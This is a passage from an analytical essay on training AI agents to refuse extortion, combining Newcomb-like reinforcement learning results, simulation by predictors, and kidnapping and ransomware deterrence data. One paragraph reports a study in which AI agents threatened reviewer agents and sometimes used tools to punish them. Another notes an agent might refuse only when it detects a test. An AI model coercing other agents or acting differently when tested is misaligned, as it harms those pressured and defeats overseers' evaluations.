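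Whether that works depends on what the predictor can see. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes a simulator who can predict an agent's random choices from one who sees only their probabilities. Suppose an agent draws a rule, "pay" or "refuse", at the start of each episode. If threateners know only that it draws "pay" half the time, threats are equally common after either draw. Earlier rewards carry no information about the draw, so crediting the draw with them adds nothing on average. If threateners can predict the draw itself, perhaps because they know the seed of the random number generator, threats are rarer in episodes where the agent draws "refuse". Even an ordinary return from the start of the episode would then credit refusing.

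### Ratifiable policies

In decision theory, a policy is ratifiable if its actions are still the best available given that the policy is in place. This is the same condition as performative stability.

In the worked example, always paying passes the test. Always refusing fails it, and so does any policy that sometimes refuses.

A longer return can change this when threateners respond to past behaviour. If they remember only the agent's last response and the boundary discount is 0.9, then by the earlier calculation refusing is the better choice whatever the agent normally does, so refusing becomes ratifiable and always paying does not. If threateners instead predict the policy, one payment brings no extra threats. Paying once then gains 7 whatever the discount, so refusing is never ratifiable.

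Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learning in environments where rewards and later situations can depend on the agent's probability of choosing each action as well as on the action it takes. Their value-based learners estimate the value of each action in each situation and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

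In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box earns 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box, and otherwise 0. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so only taking both is ratifiable. However, an agent that always takes both earns 5, while one that always takes one box earns 10.

They proved that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the highest-rated action almost every time, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. If the policy included an inferior action, the learner would eventually rate that action lower and move away from the policy. The common methods they examined, including Q-learning, have accurate estimates in the long run if they keep trying every action and the environment responds smoothly to the policy. Such a learner cannot settle on refusing when threateners predict its policy.

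This seems to conflict with an earlier result. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that unmodified algorithms reached the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. The difference may come from how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues note that if a predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which each action has its own average reward.

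Their result is weaker if the agent stops trying some actions. The actions it still takes must be equally good, but one it never tries could be better. An agent that already refuses every threat and never experiments with paying could therefore go on refusing. A few experiments could easily end this, because the agent would learn that paying loses less than refusing.

### Learners that never settle

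Bell and colleagues also found environments in which a learner cannot settle on any policy. In the old puzzle Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks its highest-rated action, except in a shrinking share of random trials, never chooses evenly, so it cannot settle.

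A learner whose choices depend more smoothly on its estimates can do better. In a variant where the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, it reliably found that policy if its randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even this learner drifts away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close. In a third problem, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied their probabilities, and the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The learners went through cycles that grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues think these learners never settle, but could not prove it.

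Threats could produce similar cycles. Suppose threateners prepare the harm only for agents they expect to refuse, and bluff with the rest. An agent known to pay would do better to refuse, because the threat is a bluff, and an agent known to refuse would do better to pay. If the chance that a threat is real equals the agent's probability of refusing, the only ratifiable policy is to pay 70% of the time, since refusing then loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, the same as paying. A company's agent might never settle on that policy, and could alternate between long spells of paying and refusing.

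These results cover simple value-based learners, and Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods as an open question. In the worked example, the handling term has the same effect on those methods, because it always pushes them towards paying.

### Planning with a predictor in the model

An agent can avoid the problem by scoring each whole policy together with the predictor's reaction to it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from uncertainty that it cannot. For the second kind, the agent assumes the worst case and picks the policy that does best in it.

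In their Newcomb test, the visible box held $1 and the closed box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability of taking only the closed box, and the predictor read that probability with an accuracy α between 0.5, which is guessing, and 1. Always taking only the closed box, rather than both, raises the chance that it is full by 2α − 1 but gives up $1. It is therefore the better policy when 10 × (2α − 1) is more than 1, which means α is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of that threshold.

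The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test involved no learning. A planner that scored policies by ordinary expected value would have made the same choices with the same information. The experiment therefore supports scoring policies instead of actions, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent could discover how threateners predict it.

Two other experiments tested the worst-case rule itself. In the first, an agent chose between two options whose chances of success could change at every step, within the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. It always chose the second option, which guaranteed at least 0.4 on average, and would have kept doing so even if the first option had done better for a long time.

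In the second, one option succeeded 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better option occasionally carried a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started 99% sure the world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent's median regret was about 610, and the infra-Bayesian agent's was about 10. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

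Caution of this kind does not always favour refusing. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether threateners predict its policy, as in the worked example, or ignore it and threaten the agent in 80% of episodes. Refusing could lose 8 per episode, while paying would lose at most 2.4, so a worst-case planner would pay. If threateners who ignored the policy made threats in only 5% of episodes, the planner would refuse, because refusing would lose 0.5 whichever kind of threatener the agent faced, while paying could lose 2.4.

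### When the agent may be inside the test

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that causal decision theory can favour taking one box if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. The person deciding cannot tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real participant's box. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box gains an expected $500,000 and gives up an expected $500, for a net gain of $499,500. The argument assumes that the simulated participant cares about what the real one receives. Neal notes that an AI on an ordinary computer would be easy to duplicate exactly, but leaves open whether the right choice is the same for an AI as for a human.

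The argument carries over to threats with one complication. Suppose that a threatener tests a copy of the agent before every episode. If the copy pays, this adds 0.75 to a basic threat rate of 0.05. The agent pays with probability c and cannot tell tests from real threats. Refusing in a test avoids an expected loss of 0.75 × (10 − 7c). Refusing a real threat costs 7, and real threats arrive at a rate of 0.05 + 0.75c. The net gain from refusing is

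0.75 × (10 − 7c) − 7 × (0.05 + 0.75c) = 7.15 − 10.5c.

This is the total gradient from the worked example with the opposite sign, because c measures paying. Judging acts by their effects recovers the frequency term once the test counts as one of the agent's own decisions. It also recovers the trap, so always paying and always refusing are both ratifiable here.

A developer could build this into training by having a simulated threatener test the agent within the same episode as the threat. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study environments that simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. The tests would have to look exactly like real threats, or the agent would learn to refuse in tests and give in otherwise, which would deter threateners only until they noticed.

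### How the four remedies fare

| Remedy | Threateners read the record | Threateners predict the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Longer return | Credits refusals if it outlasts the threateners' memory | Gives no credit at any length, unless the return includes the threateners' tests |
| Comparing whole policies | Works once each version's record has settled | Works without waiting for a record |
| Outer selection | Works if records change before updates undo the refusals | Works if threateners test each learner separately and updates don't undo the refusals first |
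| Foresight in the reward | Can use the value of a good record or a penalty for paying | Needs a penalty for paying |

Prediction helps outer selection in one way, because threateners who test a refusing copy would leave it alone at once, even if the agent it replaced had a record of paying. But if they test only the model that the company has released, the ranking favours learners that pay, as it does when copies share a record.

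If threateners don't read records, an end-of-episode value for a good record gives no credit for refusing. A penalty of more than 7 for paying still works. To match the true gradient, the penalty would have to be about 2.8 for an agent that always pays and 150 for one that always refuses. The second figure is so large because an agent that always refuses receives a threat in only one episode in twenty, so that one decision has to receive the credit for all the episodes without threats.

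### How to tell the two kinds of threatener apart

Bell and colleagues give an example of how a randomised experiment can miss the effect of a policy. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen. Careful driving causes fewer accidents and takes only a little longer, so it looks better. When a company then deploys cars that everyone knows to be careful, other drivers cut them off.

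A company could run the same experiment with threats by having one version of its agent refuse at random. If threateners who saw a refusal return less often than those who saw a payment, they are responding to past behaviour. If both groups return equally often, refusing may not deter threats, or threateners may be predicting the policy, and the company could not tell which from this experiment.

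Changing an agent's policy can show whether threateners respond to its past behaviour or to the policy itself. Suppose an agent that has always paid starts refusing everything. In its first 20 episodes, it will receive about 15 threats if threateners look at how it responded to the last 100, but only about one if they test the current version. If threats fall before the agent has refused any, its record cannot be the cause. A company could also announce a refusal policy some weeks before deploying it. If threats fell in the meantime, threateners were probably responding to the announcement.

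Whether threateners respond to the policy itself probably also depends on how much it costs to test. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* shows that if simulation is expensive enough, nobody uses it and the original game is unchanged. If someone pays the simulator to use it, the simulated player in effect commits to a policy first, and the other player responds to it. Between these extremes, a threatener should test only when the information is worth the cost. Suppose it gains 3 from a target that pays, spends 4 on carrying out a threat against one that refuses, and thinks the two equally likely. Threatening without testing loses 0.5 on average, so it would make no threat. Testing first and threatening only payers gains 1.5 on average before the cost of the test, so it would pay up to 1.5 for the test. Developers who publish their models' weights make such tests cheap, and should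 probably expect more threateners who test first.

Some cases fall in between. A threatener might send the deployed agent a small trial demand to see how it responds. The company's logs would contain the response, so a return that covered both the trial and the later threats could credit a refusal. If the threatener ran the trial on a private copy instead, the logs would have no record of it. A threatener with an old copy predicts a policy that the developer may since have changed. The agent's refusals will not deter that threatener until it obtains a newer copy, however consistent they have become.

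## Whether refusing lowers the number of threats, and whether that can be measured

All four remedies depend on how many threats a refusing policy prevents. Nobody can count threats that were never made, so a developer has to compare the number that arrives with an estimate of how many would have arrived under another policy.

In the worked example, the agent loses 3 by paying a threatener and 10 by refusing, so refusing is the better policy only if it cuts the number of threats by more than 70%. The example assumes that refusing cuts threats by 94%, from 80% of episodes to 5%. Most of the evidence on whether real threateners react that strongly comes from kidnapping and ransomware.

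### Concessions to kidnappers

The United States and Britain say that they make no concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while several other governments reportedly pay. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings in three groups of countries, using a changepoint model, which looks for dates when the underlying rate of events shifts. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler gives the rule of thumb that each hostage freed by a concession leads to roughly one more kidnapping.

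In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Jenkins (2018) lists how often kidnappers won concessions in each group.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

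Kidnappers won concessions in fewer than one in four cases involving countries that reportedly pay, and in about one in ten involving Americans. This difference is smaller than the countries' reputations suggest.

An 87% increase from making concessions is equivalent to a 47% decrease from refusing them. If an agent's threateners reacted like these kidnappers, refusing would be the better policy only if the loss from refusing each threat were less than 1.87 times the loss from paying. In the worked example, it is 3.3 times as large. The comparison is rough because it treats the difference between conceding sometimes and conceding less often as the difference between always paying and never paying.

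Jenkins doubts that the US policy deters kidnappers at all. Kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, more than any other nationality in his comparison, followed by 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. He also cites two studies that found little sign of deterrence. Loertscher and Milton, at West Point, concluded in 2015 that jihadist groups mostly take whoever is available. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, at the think tank New America, examined 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

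Both studies found that hostages' fates differed widely by nationality. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. They killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners, though Jenkins attributes part of that gap to hostility towards the United States. The harm that follows a refusal is therefore easier to see in the records than any kidnapping the refusal prevented, and the same is true of harm and prevented threats in an agent's return.

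### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues estimate how a group's kidnapping rate changes after kidnappers succeed, whereas the other two studies look at whose citizens kidnappers take most often. In Sandler's view, Americans could top that list and still be safer than if their government paid ransoms. A list of victims also reflects where people travel, so kidnappers in North Africa may take more French citizens because more French people are there.

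The numbers are also small, averaging about eight kidnapped Americans a year. If that rate were otherwise steady, ten years of records on each side of a policy change would usually be enough to detect a 40% fall, but detecting a 10% fall would take about 190 years on each side. The rate was not steady, though. It fell from 118 kidnappings in the 1990s, a count that lacks data for 1993, to 48 in the 2000s. Deterrence might explain the fall, since the US government kept to its policy more strictly after 2001, but the main locations shifted at the same time, from Colombia to Iraq and Afghanistan, which could also explain it.

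Hidden payments make it hard to separate countries that pay from countries that refuse. European governments deny paying ransoms, and American families and companies may pay privately. In the 1980s the US government secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers who know about such deals have less reason to believe an official refusal. Researchers will also count some payers as refusers if they don't know about the deals.

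Policing also affects the results. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, and by the end of 1970 it was releasing 70 for the Swiss ambassador, which suggests that concessions encouraged the kidnappers. But Brazil also arrested thousands of people, and by the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined there, in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions, and in Argentina, where the government refused but companies paid. Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduced kidnapping more than any policy on concessions did.

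### Ransomware payments and payment bans

Ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data to extort payment, produces more cases. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the analysis firm Chainalysis put the share of victims who paid at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. The number of attacks that gangs claimed still rose by 50% in 2025, when it should have fallen if refusals deterred gangs quickly. In reports to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, payments fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from $1.1 billion to $734 million, but incidents fell only from 1,512 to 1,476 (Nawrocki 2025, *Ransomware Payments Dwindle as Governments Fight Back*).

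These figures don't prove that refusing fails, because attacks might have risen faster if more victims had paid. The rise in attacks may also have lowered the payment rate, rather than the reverse. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the average price criminals pay for access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Cheaper access lets gangs attack victims who probably won't pay, which raises the number of attacks and lowers the payment rate. The gangs also lost little income, since the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000.

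Researchers disagree on how many ransomware victims pay. In a 2026 survey by the security company Sophos, 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. SC Media UK's *Ransomware Resilience* reports a figure of 31% from the telecoms company Verizon, along with doubts about whether the official numbers reflect reality. The figures differ partly because they cover different groups of victims, and perhaps also because some companies pay without disclosing it.

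Payment bans should be a cleaner test, because a law changes many victims' behaviour at once. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms to kidnappers for a time with little apparent effect. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) gives the reason as deterrence, because criminals would gain nothing from attacking organisations that cannot pay.

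A ban on ransom payments can deter criminals only if they know which organisations it covers. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government will tell infrastructure companies that the ban applies to them but will not publish a list. The government did not answer a question about how the law would deter criminals who don't know which organisations it covers. Hospitals and schools are easier to recognise as covered, so any deterrent effect should probably appear there first.

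The plan also makes measurement harder, because it requires medium and large organisations to report attacks within 72 hours. Recorded attacks will probably rise once that rule takes effect, even if real attacks fall. Comparing organisations that are banned from paying ransoms with those that aren't, using only data from after that date, would avoid part of the problem. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* also considered a complete ban, which would have left no unbanned organisations in the country to compare with.

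A similar comparison is possible in the United States. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban on ransom payments by public bodies covers schools and the state university, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions. If attackers know the law and bans deter them, the ratio of attacks on schools to attacks on other public bodies should be lower in North Carolina than in Florida.

### Experiments with language models

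Using simulated threateners would avoid many of these problems, since an experimenter can record every decision they make, including decisions not to threaten. Researchers have not done this in the published experiments with language models.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested whether one agent could pressure another into approving something it was reviewing. Depending on the model, the first agent made conditional threats in anywhere from 0% to nearly 100% of transcripts. Two Claude models almost never made threats in their messages, but each used a tool to punish the reviewer in about a quarter of transcripts. In 80% of the 5,693 transcripts that contained a threat and ended in rejection, the reviewer named the coercion, and in 77% it said the coercion had no bearing on its assessment.

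A threatener who reads such a message learns something about the reviewer's policy as well as its answer to one threat. Approvals are harder to interpret, because in 71 sentences from approval messages that mentioned the threats or their costs, no reviewer gave them as a reason to approve. A developer therefore can't tell from the messages which reviewers gave in, and would have to compare approval rates with and without threats.

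*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a repeated game in which two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, without knowing how many periods there will be. Attacking an opponent who does nothing brings the best payoff. But the game ends after the first attack, so no agent can build a record of how it responds to attacks.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote scenarios and labeled those in which the threatener will probably make new threats. These labels could help show whether a model refuses more often when its reputation is at stake, but they can't show whether refusing lowers the number of threats, because no further threats follow in the experiment.

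Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one language model reads another's record and then decides whether to threaten it. It would be fairly simple to run, but the results would depend on which model played the threatener. The experiment could show no deterrence if that model threatened in nearly every transcript or never threatened.

### How many episodes a measurement takes

Suppose a company gives one group of agents a paying policy and another a refusing policy, and counts threats. The usual formula for the number of episodes needed in each group is

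n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two threat rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 10% to 9%, the bracket is 0.0900 + 0.0819 and the difference squared is 0.0001, so n is about 13,500.

| Threat rate when paying | Threat rate when refusing | Episodes per group |
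|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 190 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |

The fall in the threat rate from 80% to 5% in the worked example would be detectable with fewer than ten episodes per group. A fall from 10% to 9% would be hard to detect, but it would be too small to justify refusing given the example's losses, since refusing agents would lose 0.9 per episode and paying agents 0.3.

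Small differences matter more when a training method improves the policy in small steps. In the worked example, an agent lowers its threat rate from 10% to 9% by paying 5.3% of threats instead of 6.7%. The change is worth making because it saves about 0.09 per episode, but a learner would need about 27,000 episodes across the two groups to confirm that the threat rate had changed.

The two groups must also have separate reputations. If threateners see only that the company pays half the time, both groups in the worked example receive threats in 42.5% of episodes, and the company would conclude that refusing deters nobody and loses 7 more each time. Even if only half the threateners cannot tell the groups apart, a true fall from 10% to 9% looks like a fall from 9.75% to 9.25%, and each group needs about 54,000 episodes to detect it.

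Episodes that share a reputation are not independent evidence, because a single rumour can change the threat rate in all of them. Suppose each reputation covers 1,000 episodes, and the correlation between episodes with the same reputation is only 0.01. The company then needs eleven times as many episodes as it would if they were independent, or about 150 separate reputations per group, which few companies could arrange outside a simulation.

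A comparison between groups also counts diverted threats twice. In Argentina in the 1970s, when the government refused to negotiate, guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives instead, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. If threateners similarly moved from a company's refusing agents to its paying ones, the threat rates might go from 10% for each group to 5% and 15%. The measured difference would be ten points, although the total number of threats stayed the same. If every agent refused, the threats might move to other companies, or the rate might return to 10%.

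All these figures assume that threateners respond in a stable way. If a threatener can change its behaviour arbitrarily, no sample is large enough to measure the effect of refusing, for the same reasons that limit what can be guaranteed about policy regret.

### Paying some of the time

A developer who can measure deterrence still has to decide which policy to reward, and always refusing may be stricter than necessary. Suppose a threatener gains 3 when the target pays and loses 2 when it has to carry out the threat. If the target pays with probability c, the threatener expects

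3c − 2(1 − c) = 5c − 2,

which is positive only when c is above 0.4. A target that pays less than 40% of the time already makes threats unprofitable.

The threshold is the threatener's cost divided by the sum of its gain and cost. In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 and loses $500 if she presses her button, so Bob can pay up to a third of the time without making her threat profitable. The essay then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to press it whenever she carries out her threat, her cost rises to $2,500 and the threshold to 71%.

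An agent can lose less by paying some of the time than by always refusing, because some threats arrive whatever its policy. Suppose 5% of episodes contain a threat regardless of how often the agent pays, and all other threateners stay away from agents that pay less than 40% of the time. An agent that pays 30% of the time then loses about 0.40 per episode, compared with 0.50 for one that always refuses.

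But the saving of 0.10 is small compared with the loss from misjudging the threatener's costs. If carrying out the threat cost the threatener 1 instead of 2, the threshold would be 25%, and the agent paying 30% would receive threats in 80% of episodes and lose about 6.3 in each. A developer would have to be about 98% sure of the threatener's costs for partial payment to be the better choice.

The threshold also needs a margin, because threateners see only a sample of the agent's behaviour. In records of 100 threats, an agent that pays 39% of the time would appear to pay more than 40% of the time in over a third of the records, while one that pays 30% of the time would do so in about 1%.

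In practice, the payment rate at which attacks stop being profitable may be far lower. If a ransomware gang's only cost were $439 for network access, and every payer sent the median payment of about $60,000, the gang would break even when 0.7% of its victims paid. Gangs have other costs, but a payment rate of 28.8% is probably still well above their break-even rate, which may be why it has not reduced attacks.

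Ordinary training cannot keep an agent at a partial payment rate, because every threat moves it towards paying. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, the agent's payment rate would rise from 20% to above 40% after about seven threats, which would take about 140 episodes at a threat rate of 5%. Threateners would then notice that threatening the agent had become profitable, and the threat rate would jump to 80%. After about 27 more episodes, the agent's payment rate would reach 90%.

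A fixed bonus for refusing does not help, because the agent learns always to refuse if the bonus is above 7 and always to pay if it is below. At exactly 7, every mixture of paying and refusing is equally good for the agent. Adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) can keep the agent at a given mixture, but only for threats of one size. With an entropy weight of 1 and a refusal bonus of 8.4, the agent pays 20% of the time when the threatened loss is 10, but about 65% of the time when it is 12.

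A developer could instead take the choice away from the learned policy and have a separate program draw a random number for each threat to decide whether the agent pays. Training would then not change how often the agent pays, and the developer could adjust that rate as evidence about the threatener came in.

### When refusing deters nobody

If threateners gain from carrying out the threat, the threshold falls to zero and no rate of refusal is high enough to deter them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions mafia members who win respect by following through, and the same motive could lead an extortionist to punish one company to frighten others. Jenkins describes terrorist groups that make demands they expect governments to reject, so they can kill the hostages and blame the government. Others take hostages for publicity or as shields against air strikes, and get what they want whether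 or not anyone pays.

Refusing also has little effect if someone else meets the demand. Most American hostages after 1973 came home without a change in official policy, because other governments, families or employers made the concessions. An AI agent could refuse every demand while the company's insurer or a worried manager settled with the extortionist, who would then come back.

A third party's information can weaken deterrence as well. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) revisits the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, in which a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors and can fight or tolerate each one that enters its market. Fighting costs more than tolerating, so the monopolist would not fight the last competitor. Fighting the second-to-last would therefore deter no one, so the monopolist would tolerate that one too, and the same reasoning runs back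 to the first. Later models allow a small chance that the monopolist likes to fight. In a long series, an ordinary monopolist would then fight early entrants to look tough, so competitors stay out.

The 2026 paper adds public signals about the monopolist's true type that arrive in every period, whatever the monopolist does. These signals reduce the value of pretending, so the monopolist may fail to deter everyone even in an arbitrarily long series. An agent whose weights or test results are public is in a similar position. If threateners can see from them that the agent would usually pay, a few refusals will not convince them otherwise.

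Finally, threateners may be unable to tell one company's agent from another's. Suppose they can't distinguish among a hundred agents, 45 of which always pay, and the threshold is 40%. If one agent switches to refusing, it loses 7 more on every threat and receives as many threats as before. The same is true for the next three that switch. Threats become unprofitable only when a sixth agent switches, and then they stop for all hundred, including the 39 that still pay. An experiment on any of the first four would correctly show that refusing had no effect on the number of threats.
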